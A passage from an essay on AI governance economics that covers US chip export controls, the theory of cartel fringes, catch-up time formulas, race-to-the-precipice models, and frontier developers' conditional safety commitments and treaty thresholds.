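The performance effect matters most to a company selling access to its model, while the access effect matters most to a government worried about a particular capability. For that government, the estimates in the table imply a deadline of eight months to two and a half years, though it could be shorter because followers add compute and can download weights.

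### Export controls before November 2026

The United States tries to delay entry by Chinese laboratories by limiting the chips they can obtain. This imposes a cost on them that American laboratories do not face, so it is a barrier to entry even under Stigler's narrow definition.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, or to any company anywhere whose headquarters or parent was in China, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

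The US government has both tightened and loosened the barrier. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. Sellers must also show that the chips do not take factory capacity away from American orders.

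Chinese companies had meanwhile got round the purchase ban by renting computing time from data centres in neighbouring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for restricted chips fell in China and rose in those countries, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand becoming regular top-ten importers. BIS had banned exports "for an entity" based in China in October 2023, but had not stated that this covered renting.

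### The rule on foreign data centres

BIS released a rule to close the remote-access route to advanced semiconductors on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order prescribes.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips must get a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies may continue renting chips to recommend products and posts.

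The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Finally, factories that make or package advanced chips for designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to show that a chip is not meant for AI. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have its chips made abroad.

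The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. At the 40 per cent average assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about 21 years to train GPT-4.5 but five months to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

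A fixed threshold becomes less restrictive every year. If efficiency improves threefold annually, two years from now the same 750 chips could produce the equivalent of GPT-4.5 in a little over two years. At MIRI's figure of twentyfold, they could do it in less than three weeks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches the same conclusion about AI arms-control treaties, whose inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware.

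According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to one data centre, or to several that share work as a unit. Read literally, it would let a laboratory rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. This would not help much with pretraining a frontier model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but many experiments can run on separate clusters.

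BIS's authority to regulate companies that provide computing capacity is open to challenge. The bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover this service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The bureau now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over it.

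### Smuggled and Chinese chips

Smuggling is harder to measure than renting. Malaysia's import figures don't distinguish chips that stay in local data centres from chips later sent to China. Power use can help to separate them, since 10,000 working H100s draw about 14 megawatts and chips that have left the country draw no power in Malaysia. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use. The incentive to smuggle will remain as long as Chinese buyers pay more than the official price, as it did for tin miners in Southeast Asia.

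Chinese companies, including Huawei, also design AI chips. Chinese factories have trouble making these chips in large numbers and at the highest performance because they cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which is why the new limits on foreign factories matter.

Export controls help these companies by giving them customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. The tin council's price floor helped Brazil's miners in a similar way. But China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, so only part of its progress is a response to the controls. Selling China some American chips, as the January rule allows, takes customers away from Chinese designers but also gives Chinese laboratories more compute.

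### Do the controls work?

Chinese laboratories seem short of compute, judging by Zhipu's delayed releases and Moonshot's pause in new sign-ups. If they could legally buy as many chips as they wanted, the 16-to-1 ratio would almost certainly be lower.

The evidence that export controls speed up substitution is equally real, but most of it concerns ways around the controls rather than replacements for American chips. Laboratories began renting computing power soon after chips became hard to buy, and the data centres they rented from still used Nvidia hardware. The shortage also gives laboratories a reason to distil other companies' models and economise on compute.

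If the November rule halved the compute available to a Chinese laboratory and nothing else changed, the laboratory would need about eight more months to reach a given capability with the compute required falling 3-fold a year, and about two more months with it falling 60-fold. This delay would matter to a developer with a lead of six or seven months. It would be a one-off gain, however, and delaying the laboratory further would require cutting its chip supply again.

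These barriers do not constrain Google, Meta or xAI, which can buy whatever TSMC can make. Even against China, the barrier depends on policy that has changed direction three times in two years. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps a 2025 rule suspended until 10 January 2027. The rule would have extended BIS restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. China's suspension of its October 2025 rare earth controls ends on the same day. Chip controls are evidently part of a wider trade bargain, and a Chinese laboratory's access to compute next year may depend partly on US negotiations over rare earth magnets.

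## How large a fringe restraint can tolerate

Halving a Chinese laboratory's supply of chips would set it back by two to eight months. Whether a laboratory that far behind can undermine an American slowdown depends on the slowdown's purpose. A group that wants to raise prices can tolerate many outsiders if its own market share is large enough, and a group that only wants to reduce total output can tolerate more. A group that wants to prevent a disaster may not be able to tolerate any.

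### A 20 per cent price rise

Suppose the members want to raise the price by 20 per cent, and demand and fringe supply both have an elasticity of 0.5. The members' sales will fall by 20 per cent times the elasticity of residual demand. If they hold half the market, that elasticity is 1.5, so they have to cut output by 30 per cent.

| Members' share of the market | Cut they need | Leakage | Their revenue | They profit if a unit costs more than |
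|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 17% | up 2% | nothing: they always profit |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | down 16% | 53% of the old price |
| 30% | 57% | 41% | down 48% | 85% of the old price |
| about 18% | 100% | 45% | none left | no cost is high enough |

Members with less than about 18 per cent could close every mine or well they own and the price would still not rise by a fifth. For a price rise p, written as a fraction, the smallest workable share is

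minimum share = p(d + f) / (1 + pf)

A group can be large enough to reach its target price and still be worse off for doing so. To raise the price by 20 per cent without losing revenue, the members need three quarters of the market. With half the market, they gain only if producing less saves them a lot, and Gulf oil producers save little because their costs are very low.

In the first year the members need a much smaller market share. If both elasticities are 0.1, the minimum share is about 4 per cent, and members with half the market need to cut output by only 6 per cent. A group that judges its size by first-year figures will overestimate how large a fringe it can tolerate.

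Without the Emirates, OPEC+ produces about 42 per cent of the world's crude. Under Golombek and colleagues' long-run elasticities, the group would have to cut its output by about a quarter, or 8.5 million barrels a day, to achieve a lasting 20 per cent rise in the oil price. In 2022 it announced a cut of 2 million barrels a day.

### A smaller total

If members land half the cod and cut their catch by 30 per cent, the total falls by 15 per cent when outsiders do nothing, and by 10 per cent when they replace a third of the cut. This leakage offsets the same proportion of a small cut as of a large one, so even a small group reduces the total catch.

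But a small group cannot achieve much. If members with half the catch stopped fishing altogether, the total would fall by a third at the same rate of leakage. If members with 30 per cent of the catch also stopped fishing, and outsiders replaced 41 per cent of the cut, the total would fall by only 18 per cent. If the cod need a 25 per cent reduction in the catch to recover, the smaller group cannot achieve it even by not fishing at all.

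### When one outsider is enough

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round, low-lying island on which each citizen owns a wedge of land and the stretch of sea wall at its end. A storm that gets over the lowest stretch floods the whole island. If nine people build to two metres and the tenth to half a metre, all ten have half a metre of protection. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link case and contrasted it with the best-shot case, such as several batteries firing at one incoming missile, where only the most accurate shot counts.

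When any single producer can cause the harm that restraint is meant to prevent, prevention is a weakest-link problem, and restraint can tolerate almost no outsiders. The incentives are better than in a cartel, though. If islanders each build part of a shared sea wall, one who builds lower than the neighbours floods his own land, so each has a reason to match the rest if the wall is worth its cost. An AI developer outside a slowdown may not see the same reason to match the others' restraint, because it may doubt the danger or expect to earn a great deal before anything goes wrong.

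Real harms are also less certain than the flood in Hirshleifer's sea wall example. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 40 per cent. If six of them stop, it falls to 19 per cent, which is well worth having even though four outsiders remain. If each developer has a 50 per cent chance, stopping the same six lowers the chance of at least one disaster only from 99.9 to 94 per cent. The more dangerous each developer is, the closer the problem comes to Hirshleifer's sea wall.

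### Misuse, loss of control and commercial pressure

Misuse comes closest to the weakest-link case, because a criminal needs only one capable model that will help him. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Restraint aimed at preventing this harm can tolerate any number of laboratories below the threshold, but perhaps not even one above it with weak safeguards. Caution by the other laboratories still has some value, because many would-be attackers will try the most popular chatbots and give up.

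Outsiders also make precautions more expensive. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic says developers of the most capable systems should protect their models against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats, so a single capable government outside it could determine how much every member must spend on security.

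The risk of losing control depends more on each developer's chance of failing. Amodei argues that this chance depends on how carefully a company trains its model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He also expects carefully built systems to be among the best defences against careless ones. Defence would then be a best-shot good, meaning that the strongest contributor sets the level of protection, so slowing the strongest developer would weaken it.

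Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, is not persuaded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate and thinks its race towards superintelligence draws others in. If he is right, a leader that slows down removes a real risk even while outsiders carry on. Representative Casar and Senator Sanders, who want a ban, would reply that this does not remove enough of the risk. The three positions differ largely over how likely a careful developer is to fail, for which nobody has a reliable estimate.

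As in the price case, commercial pressure varies in strength. It depends on how far behind the outsiders are, because a company that slows down loses some customers to close rivals but few to distant ones.

### Tolerance in months

Let L be the members' lead in months, r their new pace as a fraction of their old one, and g the outsiders' pace on the same scale. Outsiders gain g − r months of ground every month, so they draw level after

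catch-up time = L / (g − r)

If g is no higher than r, they never do. The table uses a two-month lead for a rival frontier developer and the seven-month average for Chinese laboratories. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wrote in his November essay that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the last column uses 12 months.

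| Catch-up time in months | Lead of 2 | Lead of 7 | Lead of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members pause, outsiders keep their pace (r = 0, g = 1) | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Members at half speed, outsiders keep their pace (r = 0.5, g = 1) | 4 | 14 | 24 |
| Members pause, outsiders slow to 0.7 | about 3 | 10 | about 17 |
| Members at half speed, outsiders slow to 0.7 | 10 | 35 | 60 |

If outsiders keep their pace, a six-week pause shortens the participants' lead by six weeks. Chinese laboratories that started seven months behind would still be more than five months behind when the pause ended, but a rival that started two months behind would have almost caught up.

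Rearranging the formula gives the slowest pace at which members can keep their lead until their safety work is done. Suppose that work takes a year and outsiders continue at full speed. Members can slow to 42 per cent of their old pace and stay ahead for the year if their lead is seven months, but only to 83 per cent if it is two months. One American rival outside the agreement and two months behind therefore restricts members much more than all the Chinese laboratories together, which are seven months behind.

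If outsiders keep their pace, members cannot increase the total delay by slowing down instead of pausing. A seven-month lead lets them delay the frontier by seven months, whether they pause or work at half speed for 14 months. If outsiders slow to 70% of their normal pace, a pause delays the frontier by 10 months and half speed delays it by 17.5. This comparison overstates the advantage of half speed, since a full pause would give outsiders less to copy and probably slow them further.

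Much depends on g. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, which strengthens the case for the United States to regulate without waiting for China. In the formula, this amounts to claiming that g falls when r does. Suppose, for example, that half of a Chinese laboratory's progress is its own, and that the other half comes from American work and shrinks in proportion to the lead. If the Americans pause, a seven-month lead then lasts nearly 10 months instead of seven. If they go at half speed, the lead halves about every 10 months and never quite disappears.

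The half-and-half split is a guess, and followers could also speed up. METR estimates that AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic. If it doubled the outsiders' pace while the members went at half speed, a seven-month lead would disappear in less than five months.

Sometimes an outsider is already at the frontier when the restraint begins, so L is zero. Members can still reduce their own contribution to the danger, but they cannot slow the frontier.

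### A race for one prize

The catch-up formula takes everyone's pace as given. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), asked how much safety competing teams would choose. In their model each team has some capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most left over builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level s is between 0 and 1, and disaster follows with probability 1 − s.

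A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can just overtake by choosing a little less than s − D, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as es is no more than D, so the leader can afford a safety level of at most

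s = D / e

with an upper limit of 1. A longer lead pays for more safety, and more enmity uses it up.

Suppose full safety means giving up a year of progress. With enmity at its maximum, a leader seven months ahead chooses a safety level of 58 per cent, which leaves a 42 per cent chance of disaster. With a two-month lead, the chance is 83 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, a seven-month lead is enough for full safety, but a two-month lead still leaves a 67 per cent chance of disaster. These figures follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show why a group might care more about its nearest competitor than about the number of competitors.

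Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams raise the danger and, surprisingly, so does more information. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance averages 67 per cent if every team knows all the capabilities, because a team that can see how far behind it is knows exactly how much safety to give up. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent.

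OpenAI now publishes its progress on perplexity, which is risky by this reasoning. But it does so to help establish a shared standard, and the teams in the model have no way to agree on one. In the model, there is also only one prize, awarded once, losing teams do no harm, and followers learn nothing from the leader. More safety always means less capability in the model, although a company may find that a more reliable AI system also sells better. The model's results describe what happens without restraint and are a poor guide to whether an agreement would hold.

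### What developers promise about their competitors

Several companies' safety policies account for the fringe. Until February 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It then dropped the unconditional promise. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change notes that earlier versions already allowed the company to withdraw key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones.

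The version in force since July 2026 makes delay depend on competitors in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or that double the rate of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do so "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will also delay if necessary to ensure that it at least matches them.

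Restraint under the first promise uses up the lead and ends when the lead is gone, as in the formula. The policy does not define a significant lead in months, and Amodei's own remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests the condition will seldom hold for long.

The middle case, a close competitor with weak safeguards, matters most for outside supply. Anthropic promises no delay in that case, so one careless outsider is enough to free it to continue. Its reason is that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and its six-week delay did not depend on what other developers did. Tech Trenches had dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did, as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The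 November delay has no such condition, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

OpenAI has a similar clause with more conditions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches a "critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

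This follows Hirshleifer's reasoning that raising one stretch of a wall above the lowest stretch keeps out no more water. But several companies can apply that reasoning in turn. If one relaxes its safeguards to a little above those of the most careless developer, the next can point to both, and each step may look too small to add meaningfully to the risk. The requirement to stay more protective limits how far companies can relax, but that limit depends on how careless the most careless developer is. The clause may also change, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

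In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopted similar ones. The company removed those words, which had given it an excuse to do less, from the matching passage in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It still holds that its precautions would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

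Releases can follow the same logic as training. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Zvi suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic hold back its larger models until the end of the year. He made an exception if OpenAI released an upgrade or another company plausibly caught up with Claude Opus 5.5, so Anthropic would have given up only an advantage it could spare. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after Google had begun to launch Gemini 4, so it is debatable whether his exception applied.

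Clauses of this kind need a way to tell whether a competitor has caught up or has adequate safeguards. Zvi also mentions that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which could provide a common test, though Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories are not among its founders.

### Thresholds instead of shares

A treaty can avoid the question of how many outsiders are tolerable by defining which ones matter. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that an international authority inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, and suggested that leading developers could agree to limit the yearly growth of capability. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The fringe could then include any number of projects, as long as each stayed below the threshold.

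MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Countries would also have to track any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

Under the earlier assumptions about training costs, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring level and about five years to reach the banned level. An untracked laboratory could therefore do small experiments but not a large run. Developers have already trained models above the banned level. GPT-4.5 took about 200 times as much compute as the draft would allow, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took nearly four times the limit.

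Like the American threshold for renting chips, this limit would loosen every year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a legal run could match GPT-4.5 a little under five years after GPT-4.5 was trained. At MIRI's figure of twentyfold a year, it could do so after about 21 months. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence. Such research is far harder to police than a building full of chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it. MIRI concedes that better methods could weaken the agreement, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

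A capability threshold, such as the one OpenAI's leaders now want to base partly on perplexity, does not go out of date in this way. But inspectors can measure a model's capability only after somebody has built at least part of it, while they can count chips before a training run starts. Measuring capability may therefore come too late to prevent a harm that one outsider could cause, so a treaty against such a harm probably needs both kinds of limit.
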